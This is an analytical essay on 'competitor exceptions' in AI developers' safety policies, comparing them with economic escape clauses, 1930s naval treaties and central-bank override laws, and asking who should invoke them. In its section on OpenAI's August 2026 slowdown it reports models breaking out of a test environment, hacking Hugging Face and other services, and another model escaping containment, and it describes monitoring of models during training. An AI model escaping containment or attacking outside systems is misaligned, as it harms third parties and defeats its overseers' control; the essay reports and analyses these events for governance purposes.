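A single careless act by a competitor can still resemble a temporary shock. If a rival releases a chatbot with broken filters, the rival can repair them the next week, and the reason for an exception then disappears. Unless people have been able to download the chatbot's weights, a trigger based on that release is much closer to the economists' model of an escape clause than one based on the general state of the AI race.

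### How much can developers see?

Anyone could see that Britain was at war in 1797 or that depositors were queuing outside banks in 1866, but a developer usually has to infer what safeguards a rival uses. When OpenAI assesses the baseline risk from other companies' models, it relies on "any public evidence" of their safeguards. That evidence may make rivals' safeguards look weaker than they are, because successful attacks on a model's filters get much more attention than failed ones.

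Developers may also disagree about evidence they can all see. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A company that thinks its own methods are best could sincerely judge a competitor careless for using different ones.

The penalty of 4 for loosening first in the table above depends on other people knowing who loosened first. If nobody can check a developer's claim that its rival is careless, the developer can make that claim at any time and avoid the penalty. It then gets 12 by loosening against a careful rival, so the competitor exception has the same effect as having no rule. Canzoneri found the same problem when a central bank could excuse a missed target with a forecast that nobody could check.

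Independent evaluators with access much like an employee's could help. Amodei has proposed that every leading developer grant this access, and he calls it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun doing so. But when one company grants access, the others learn only about that company, and the trigger for a competitor exception concerns the least open rival.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

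The central banker in the worked example has roughly the same goals as society. The banker may want a little too much output, but doesn't keep the proceeds of surprise inflation. A developer that loosens its safeguards keeps the extra revenue, while most of the people who might be harmed are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent are on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

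Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could earn an extra $1 billion by loosening its filters, but this would add a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would ruin the company and cost other people $300 billion. The company's own expected loss is $0.5 billion, which is less than the extra earnings. The expected harm to everyone else is $3 billion, three times the extra earnings. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of bankruptcy or lawsuits would not make it take the full harm into account.

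*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms could slow down together more easily if they counted some of the harm to society as their own loss. The gap between a developer's losses and society's also weakens the case for letting the developer decide when to invoke the exception, since a fixed penalty works only if the person deciding weighs the benefits much as society does.

### Small increases that add up

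An argument from marginal risk makes the gap between private and public interests harder to see, because each developer compares its contribution with a danger that already exists. Suppose five developers loosen their safeguards one after another, and each raises the total risk by 10 per cent. Each can truthfully call its increase small, but together they raise the risk by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The fifth developer's increase equals nearly 15 per cent of the original risk, because it is 10 per cent of a total that the others have already raised. These figures are illustrative, but the problem would arise with any baseline that moves up after each decision.

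Whether risks accumulate like this depends on the danger. If a would-be terrorist can already get complete instructions from one unprotected chatbot, a second chatbot with the same instructions may add almost no risk. The marginal argument is strongest in this case, although a second chatbot might still help the terrorist if the first was withdrawn or made different mistakes.

The argument is much weaker for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. Suppose five developers each have a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Four of the models together create a risk of 7.8 per cent, and the fifth raises it to 9.6 per cent. The fifth model's marginal risk is therefore 1.8 percentage points, almost as high as its absolute risk of 2 per cent. The other developers' carelessness barely reduces that marginal risk, so it doesn't excuse the fifth developer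 for adding it.

### Staying stricter than the other developer

OpenAI's exception requires the company to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which might stop a spiral. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Suppose two developers have both adopted this condition. The first's filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the second's stop 95 per cent. The first could cite the second and loosen its filters to 96 per cent. The second could not then cite the first, because it would have to stay above 96 per cent and is already below that. The loosening stops after one move, since two developers can't each be stricter than the other.

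The condition prevents the two signatories from undercutting each other, but the minimum they must meet still depends on the least careful developer in the industry. If a third developer has made no such promise and its filters stop only 20 per cent of dangerous requests, both signatories can cite it and lower their own filters to just above that level.

The condition also relies on accurate measurement. Suppose both signatories start at 90 per cent, but each underestimates the other by 5 points. The first believes the second is at 85 and comes down to 86. The second then believes the first is at 81 and comes down to 82. After five such moves, one of them is at 70 per cent, although each thought at every step that it was the stricter of the two.

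Safeguards can't be ranked on a single scale either. One developer might have better filters and another better security against theft, so each could call the other reckless. Mowshowitz raised this possibility in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and suggested requiring a developer to have every protection its rival has and more, with a trusted third party checking. Two developers could then not both claim to be stricter by measuring different things. Mowshowitz also thought the exception gave developers a good incentive, because a company using it would draw attention to a competitor's recklessness, but warned that companies could easily use it as an excuse, especially when the competitor was well behind.

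### The escalator clauses in the London naval treaties

Two naval treaties of the 1930s had escape clauses that a rival's conduct could trigger. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those limits, and Britain worried about being bound by them while those two countries built more ships.

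Article 21, the escalator clause, let any of the three countries build beyond its limit if it thought that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and they could then increase their own tonnage in proportion. Italian shipbuilding could therefore lead Britain to build more, which would entitle Japan to build more too, even if Italy's ships posed no threat to Japan. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

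Japan walked out of the talks for the next treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans switched their new battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its next five battleships, so acting early on the stricter limit left it with smaller guns than the Americans.

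Article 25 of the 1936 treaty let a signatory exceed the limits on a ship's size and guns if a non-signatory built or authorised a ship that broke them. The signatory could go only as far as it thought its security required. It had to notify and consult the other signatories to try to keep any departure small.

By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. In February the three signatories asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and warned that they would otherwise assume the reports were true. Japan declined to tell them. The signatories invoked the clause at the end of March, and in June they agreed to raise the limit to 45,000 tons while keeping the 16-inch limit on guns.

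The three countries did not all use the new limit in full. The United States designed its next class of battleships for 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 unless another country in continental Europe went higher. The duty to consult may have helped, since the three negotiated one ceiling instead of each choosing its own.

The signatories were right about Japan, although they had inferred it from a refusal to answer and had underestimated the problem. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The threat of a response had not deterred Japan, which hid the ship's size from its rivals for years. A developer's internal safeguards are much easier to hide than the size of a battleship.

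The signatories never restored the old limit. War broke out in Europe in September 1939, about 15 months after they had raised it, and Britain and France suspended their treaty obligations. The treaty did not require the three countries to go back to 35,000 tons if Japan changed course, so it is unclear whether they would have. War would probably have ended the limits with or without an escalator clause. But for those 15 months, the clause let the three countries respond to a rival outside the treaty while keeping a common limit among themselves. AI developers have no common limit to preserve, so a developer that invoked a competitor exception would be choosing a new level of protection on its own.

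## Have AI developers used these clauses, and why did Anthropic rewrite its policy instead?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have formally invoked a competitor exception. Anthropic had one for more than two years and dropped it in February 2026, apparently without using it. OpenAI has had one since April 2025. When it slowed some of its training in August 2026, it was restraining itself rather than loosening its safeguards to match a rival.

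### The record of invocations

OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to "publicly acknowledge" any adjustment it made in response to a competitor, so any use of the clause should be visible. No news report of one has surfaced, but that doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI did not promise a separate announcement. A paragraph in a system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model, might satisfy the promise and escape reporters' notice. Someone would have to read every system card OpenAI has published since April 2025 to be sure.

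Before February 2026, Anthropic could have used its 2024 footnote to justify weaker safeguards by citing a careless rival. In its best-known decision from that period, in May 2025, it instead turned on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it could not show that its model was dangerous enough to need them.

Since February, Anthropic has had no exception to invoke, and the nearest equivalent is a risk report that relies on marginal risk. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August 2026 report covers both absolute and marginal risk. But a company can estimate its marginal risk without relying on the estimate to make its decision, so reporting both doesn't amount to invoking an exception.

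The lack of invocations also doesn't show that the clauses restrained developers, because a developer can amend its policy or count rivals' models in its ordinary risk assessment instead of invoking a clause.

### Requirements that one company could not meet

Anthropic amended its policy before reaching the capability levels at which the old version might have forced a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite according to GovAI, had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He says he wanted safety frameworks to push companies to prepare, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never the main aim.

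Karnofsky thinks the policy motivated Anthropic most when the target was difficult but achievable. Making a model refuse to help with biological weapons, however cleverly users disguise the request, requires good filters, but engineers also have to run them on every product, and other staff have to deal with customers whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake. He thinks a public requirement got people with other priorities to cooperate. Anthropic says it met this standard at a reasonable cost.

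The next level was much harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally understood it to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought their models might well need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

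Anthropic supports this with a RAND report, which calls the highest of five security levels "currently not possible". That is good evidence about level five, but Anthropic recommends roughly level four for the industry, so it doesn't show that the recommended standard was out of reach. That claim depends more on Karnofsky's judgement of what the company could do in two years.

Karnofsky also found that the distant target no longer motivated people. Staff could gamble on long-shot projects, or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement never took effect. Anthropic therefore replaced the distant requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it considers ambitious but achievable. One goal is to develop a way to attack its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. The company says it will publicly grade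 its progress, but it does not promise to delay a model if it misses a goal.

### Pressure on the findings

Karnofsky's second reason was that the old policy put pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If they found that it had, Anthropic could have been required to pause, which would have greatly damaged the company and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He did not think the company had made an unreasonable judgment, but he expected the pressure to grow.

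In Obstfeld's model, a policymaker won't use an escape clause even in a real emergency if the penalty is too high. Karnofsky describes a related problem, in which a company is tempted to deny that its own rule applies because following it would be burdensome. The temptation is strong because the same company decides whether the rule applies and bears the burden if it does.

Later events partly support him. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That finding could no longer force a pause, so the company had less reason to avoid it. But Anthropic also passed one of its most serious thresholds with no rule requiring it to stop, as the old policy's defenders had feared.

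Anthropic's findings were still disputed after it removed the threat of a pause. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. This doesn't mean that the risk was high, but it does suggest that a company can reach a reassuring conclusion on weak grounds even when a worrying one wouldn't force it to pause. On the other hand, the public learned of the weakness because Anthropic had shared its reasoning with METR.

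### The grey zone

The third reason is that a developer may be unable to show whether a risk is low or high. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone, and Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company may call a risk low only if it can show that the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000. Governments will step in only if somebody shows that the chance is above 1 in 100. If the best tests can only narrow it to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20, the company can't reassure anyone or convince a government to act.

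Anthropic says it is in this position with biological weapons. Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing a written test is still far from helping a novice make a pathogen. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

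The old policy would have forced a developer to stop at the bottom of the grey zone, when it could no longer show that the risk was low. Other companies and governments would have had good reason to join in only at the top. Until then, perhaps for years, the careful developer would have been the only one stopped. Karnofsky now thinks METR's 2023 exception had the same flaw, because it relied on a developer announcing that the danger was real and immediate when the developer might not know.

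This argument explains well why a warning might fail to persuade people, but it is a weaker reason to drop the pledge. A cautious rule can require safeguards whenever a developer can't show that the risk is low. Anthropic followed that rule in May 2025, and could do so because the safeguards were manageable. The grey zone is a reason to abandon the rule only if caution would mean a long pause and rivals would carry on in the meantime.

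### Why an invocation might alarm nobody

Anthropic could have kept its old policy until a threshold forced a decision, then used the exception and warned the world. METR's proposal was meant to produce such a warning. But Karnofsky expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, people would ignore the warning if Anthropic could not show that the danger was high, and other developers would learn that they could drop a promise without objection as soon as it became inconvenient.

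He also expected a lone pause to go badly, because Anthropic would seem to be exaggerating and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity and press on whatever Anthropic did. Pausing first would therefore not win their cooperation.

Karnofsky thought a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he didn't trust himself to define them well enough in advance to make a commitment. He also considered keeping the old policy and publishing the new one as the plan Anthropic would follow if it invoked its competitor exception. He decided against this because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans, and because a last-minute change would look worse than an early one.

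Nobody has tested his prediction about invoking a clause, and the political climate it was based on did not last. In February, Anthropic complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate". By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord on superintelligence that advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside AI companies. A warning that would have had little effect in February might have been better received in November. This is a reason not to treat public indifference as fixed, though it doesn't show that an earlier invocation would have brought the change forward.

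### GovAI's three options

GovAI set out three courses that Anthropic could have taken once it doubted that it could meet its own requirements.

| Option | Main drawback, according to GovAI |
|---|---|
| Keep the pledge and pause | Anthropic would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research |
| Keep the pledge and invoke the exception | Anthropic would have a reason to argue that it was adding little risk, even if it was adding a lot |
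| Drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures | Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks |

GovAI's two researchers preferred the third option, though their first reaction had been rather negative. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw less loss in the change than others did. They also valued the new risk reports, particularly because these cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place.

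Their objection to the second option applies in part to the third. Anthropic may still argue in a risk report that its models add little to the danger from competitors, and it still has an incentive to argue this when it isn't true. The new policy improves on the old footnote by requiring the company to explain the comparison, but it does not remove that incentive.

Anthropic also had options beyond these three. GovAI suggested that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither promise depends on what competitors do, and Anthropic could have made these less demanding commitments even after dropping its pledge to pause. GovAI also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for the regulation that would solve it.

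### What the critics say Anthropic gave up

The critics' strongest point is that people relied on the pledge. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects examples. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

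Hubinger answers that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the company would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but it means that readers in 2023 could not tell when the company would stop, because it could move the lines.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the more serious charge that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from a promise and then withdrew it, the pattern Barro and Gordon described. The missed chance to regulate strictly would also be the hardest loss to repair.

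Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He said the company's statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more rigid than they were, which he called poor judgement, including on his own part. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but disputed the point about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. There is some support for his view, as GovAI notes that safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But none of those laws requires a pause, and nobody can show what governments would have done without the voluntary promises.

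The critics' second point is about the switch from a strict default to a looser one. Mowshowitz notes that the old footnote rested on the claim that Anthropic would add little to the danger. Now that Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold, it might add a lot.

Without a fixed threshold, danger may also be harder to notice. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the risk rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

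The third worry is that rivals will copy the change. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI fears that some will weaken their promises without adopting the risk reports that came with the rewrite. Karnofsky hopes that others will copy the whole policy, because outsiders could then compare the reports and embarrass any company that published a poor one. There is little evidence so far. In August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which is the opposite of what GovAI feared. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, so its response is weak evidence of how a company without one would behave.

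Several of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the pledge. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought abandoning it was right, but that a company that breaks a promise should answer for it. Karnofsky complained that people who treated any loosening as dishonourable made it harder to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz replied that public anger was how the promise was enforced. The theory supports the critics here, since a promise restrains nobody if amending it carries no penalty. The theory doesn't establish how large the penalty should be, and Karnofsky himself wanted some friction, only less than he had met in more than a year of work on the rewrite.

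### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown followed an accident and a worrying test result. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune reported. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the July attacks, and that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over concerns about its cyber abilities.

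OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. Many other tasks involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

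Some of the burden will continue after the pause. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools during training and testing, and it estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

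Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy of this kind. OpenAI is at least a partial counterexample. It acted after finding that it could not rule out a danger, and it did not wait for its rivals. The framework seems to have mattered, because the finding about Astra triggered additional monitoring.

The accident makes it hard to say how much the framework achieved by itself. A company whose models have just attacked outsiders has legal, commercial and political reasons to secure its systems, regardless of its policy. Better containment also protects the company that pays for it. A developer gains less from restraint when most of the benefit goes to others, as with filters against biological weapons.

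The danger also continued despite the slowdown. OpenAI paused training again after another model escaped from a restricted environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### Anthropic delays its next model in November 2026

Anthropic's delay is a better test of the February rewrite, because no accident prompted the delay and the company had already given up its pledge to pause. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The company had decided that it could not yet provide the alignment and weight security that the next generation needed.

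| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Pretraining of its next model |
| For how long | Two weeks, with the largest planned run held back for longer | At least six weeks |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | Other research and development |
| Stated reason | An escape by its models and a possible Critical capability | A higher standard for security and alignment |

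Anthropic held back a model until its safeguards improved, which looks very much like what the old policy asked for. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without binding itself in advance. It also counts against the most pessimistic critics' prediction that Anthropic would never again let safety interfere with its plans.

Mowshowitz had written in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, at an important cost to itself, he would have been wrong about the company and would say so. The November delay probably does not meet that test. Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimated a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks.

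Lifland's figure measures only part of the delay's value, the time it gives the world. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, the benefit depends on how much harder they are to steal in January. The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), and that could matter more than the delay.

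Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up, because they don't have the original schedule to compare with the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied, plausibly, that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it.

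Both slowdowns show that a leading developer can survive holding back some work for a few weeks while its competitors carry on. Karnofsky's argument was about a much more damaging pause, which might last for years while careless rivals moved ahead. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

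The two companies also decided for themselves when to slow down, what to stop and when to resume. The old pledge was supposed to hold even when Anthropic would have preferred to continue. The November delay can't show how the company would behave then, because its leaders wanted the delay.

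## Who should be allowed to invoke the exception?

The people who know most about an emergency often gain by declaring it. A developer's engineers can find out within days how easily users can get dangerous instructions from a rival's chatbot, while a regulator might need months. But the developer also earns more if it can cite that chatbot as a reason to relax its own filters. Outsiders had little reason to want a say when Anthropic's leaders decided for themselves to slow down in November 2026, but they would have much more reason if a company's leaders decided to loosen a safeguard that way.

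In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the central banker, and the two want different things. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own rule, judges whether the exception applies, and keeps the revenue from invoking it.

### Laws for overruling a central bank

Several countries have laws that resemble Lohmann's arrangement. New Zealand, Canada and Australia give their governments much the same power as the Bank of England Act 1998 gives the British Treasury, but on different terms.

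| Law | Who decides | When | What the government must publish | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1998 act | The Treasury, after consulting the Bank's governor | Extreme economic circumstances | The order, which it lays before Parliament | 28 days unless both Houses approve, and three months at most |
| New Zealand, 1989 act | The cabinet, through an order in council (a formal order by the governor-general on ministers' advice) | Whenever it wants a different economic objective | The order | 12 months, renewable |
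| Canada, power added in 1967 | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | A disagreement that consultation has not settled | The directive, at once in the official gazette and within 15 sitting days in Parliament | Whatever period the directive specifies |
| Australia, 1959 act | The cabinet, through an order by the governor-general | A disagreement that the Treasurer and the bank's board cannot resolve | The order, the government's reasons and the board's own statement | None |

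No government has used any of these powers. Only the British law requires an emergency. Under the others, the embarrassment of overruling the central bank in public deters governments, which makes it a cost of invocation in Obstfeld's sense.

Canada gave its government the power to direct the central bank after a dispute in 1961. The government wanted easier money than James Coyne, the Bank of Canada's governor, would provide. It had no clear way to instruct him, so it introduced a bill to declare his job vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the public understanding that the government could direct the bank if they disagreed, and that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out the direction should resign. A Canadian minister who issues a directive therefore risks losing the governor.

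Australia's procedure makes the disagreement public. The bank's board and the government each put their case in writing, and Parliament receives both. The Treasurer must also tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility for the policy. A 2023 review of the bank recommended abolishing the government's power to override it, but Parliament kept the power in amended form in 2024.

These laws can't simply be copied for AI, because they are meant to correct a different mistake. Lohmann's central banker is stricter about inflation than society is, so the override exists to loosen policy in a crisis. An AI developer is probably laxer about its own safeguards than society would be, since most of the harm would fall on other people. So it is more useful for an outside authority to be able to refuse an exception than to order one. The Treasury secretary's power to refuse approval for the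 Fed's emergency lending is a closer model.

### Who decides inside OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI can advise the chief executive but cannot block a decision. Executives appoint its members to one-year terms and choose whether to reappoint them. They also appoint its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. A member who expects to object to an exception therefore has to consider how the objection might affect their reappointment.

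The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the framework, advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and does not expect the advisory group, the committee or the board to object successfully. This prediction is about how people will behave rather than what the rules say, and OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows that its leaders sometimes want caution. If they don't, however, nothing in the framework would prevent the outcome the commentary predicts.

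The same commentary supports the competitor exception, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. METR's approach made that admission harder, which suits a different problem because it gives the company more reason to keep the rule, though the public gets less information.

OpenAI also amends the framework through its ordinary procedure, in which the advisory group recommends changes and the leadership decides, so whoever can invoke the exception can rewrite it too.

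A rule like Australia's would strengthen the advisory group without giving it a veto. If OpenAI had to publish the group's objections whenever its executives overruled them, the executives would face a penalty for overruling the group, and in Lohmann's model even a modest penalty changes what the stronger party accepts. The executives might respond by appointing people who never object, so the rule would work better if somebody else chose the members.

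### Who decides inside Anthropic

Anthropic gives more people a veto. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must still both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on marginal risk, though an amendment to the policy needs only the board's approval.

The Trust's approval is the most valuable of these checks because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The developer described earlier could earn an extra $1 billion by loosening its filters, at an expected cost of $0.5 billion to itself and $3 billion to everyone else. A chief executive or a director who thinks only of shareholders would approve, but a trustee who counts everyone's losses would refuse because the $3.5 billion of harm exceeds the $1 billion gain.

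But trustees can refuse only on the basis of what they know, and the company both drafts the report and briefs the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report, and he wants it to request one next time.

Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The directors and trustees could therefore approve a marginal-risk argument before the reviewer finds a flaw in it. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the review first and may later require this. It could easily make this change now for reports that rely on marginal risk.

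How well the Trust can block unjustified exceptions depends heavily on where it gets its information. Suppose, for illustration, that the executives would approve half of all unjustified exceptions and the trustees, judging separately, would approve a fifth. If their mistakes are independent, only a tenth of unjustified exceptions get both approvals. But if the trustees rely entirely on the executives' evidence and approve whenever the executives do, half of unjustified exceptions still get through.

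Requiring both approvals also blocks some exceptions that deserve approval. If each party independently recognises a good case nine times in ten, both approve only 81 per cent of good cases. This is tolerable for a competitor exception, because a developer that is wrongly refused keeps its stronger safeguards and can apply again.

The company can change the policy that contains these rules. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* grants that the new version creates real veto points, but concludes that it depends on trusting Anthropic because the company can change it at any time. If the Trust could veto amendments to this procedure as well as decisions made under it, Anthropic would lose the easiest way around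 the veto.

### Comparing the candidates

The table lists who could hold the power to invoke or refuse a competitor exception. The times are rough estimates, except for the month that Anthropic gives its reviewers.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the trigger | Interest in loosening | Time to decide | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Good on own models and rivals' public ones, poor on rivals' secret ones | Strong | Hours | The board |
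| Internal safety body | The same | Weaker, but its members depend on the executives | Days | Usually the chief executive |
| Board | Whatever executives report | Strong if directors put shareholders first | Days | Shareholders |
| Independent trust | Briefings, plus any review it requests | No financial interest | Days or weeks | Hardly anyone outside the company |
| Outside verifier | Potentially the best, if several companies admit it | Depends on who pays | About a month | Whoever appoints it |
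| Government | Whatever the law makes companies disclose | Mixed, because it may want a national lead | Weeks or months | Voters and courts |
| Joint industry body | Whatever its members share | Strong if all members gain | Weeks | Its members |

Speed should matter less for competitor exceptions than it did in 2008. Bear Stearns was one day from bankruptcy, so a slow decision would have had the same effect as a refusal. If a developer waits a month to relax its filters, it loses some customers, but the public keeps the stronger protection in the meantime. The main case where speed does matter is the rogue-actor emergency in Anthropic's first policy, but a government would almost certainly want to be involved in that decision.

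The developer also has less of an information advantage than it appears to. It knows its own models better than anyone, but the exception depends on a competitor's models, and a competent outsider can test a competitor's public chatbot as well as the developer can.

### Outside verifiers

An evaluator who works inside several companies could make comparisons that no single company can. Suppose a developer asks for an exception because a competitor's internal model lacks adequate monitoring. An evaluator with access to both companies could say whether that is true without revealing details of either system. The evaluators Amodei proposed for verifying slowdowns would work equally well for judging these requests.

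Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the company pays them well, they depend on it. He compares this to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He quotes SE Gyges, a critic of METR, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

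METR's record is some evidence that a reviewer can stay independent of the company it reviews. METR said publicly that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, which a captured reviewer would have been unlikely to do. Anthropic also does not allow reviews by organisations with a financial interest in the company, or by individuals with close personal relationships with anyone there. But a company that dislikes a review can still decline to invite the reviewer back, unless the law prevents it.

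Changing who pays the checker can help a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories cut their pollution. Assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund would carry over easily to AI, but rechecking would be less reliable because judging a model's safeguards is much harder than measuring smoke.

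A verifier, such as an evaluation firm, is better suited to finding facts than to making the final decision. It can establish that a rival's filters fail. But deciding whether the world is then better off if a second company weakens its own filters means judging how much danger people should accept, and an evaluation firm has no particular right to make that judgement for them.

### Governments

Elected governments have the best claim to decide how much risk the public bears, but they are poorly informed. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic lists questions the company had "failed to fully answer" about security incidents. One was whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Congress could partly fix this by requiring disclosure and hiring people who understand what companies disclose, as bank regulators do.

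Governments are also slow, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into statutes, but a weaker one against letting an existing agency approve or refuse a request, since the Treasury approved six Fed programmes in a single month in 2020.

The more serious objection is that a government may want to race. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected Amodei's call for slower development, saying it would hand China an advantage. Trump added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An official who shares that view would approve any exception that helps an American company keep its lead.

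A government could go wrong even without wanting to win a race. Using the earlier figures, suppose it counts the developer's extra $1 billion and expected loss of $0.5 billion in full, but counts harm to other people only if they are its own citizens. If a tenth of the $3 billion of expected harm falls on them, the government counts a total cost of $0.8 billion, so it approves. It would refuse only if more than a sixth of the harm fell on its citizens.

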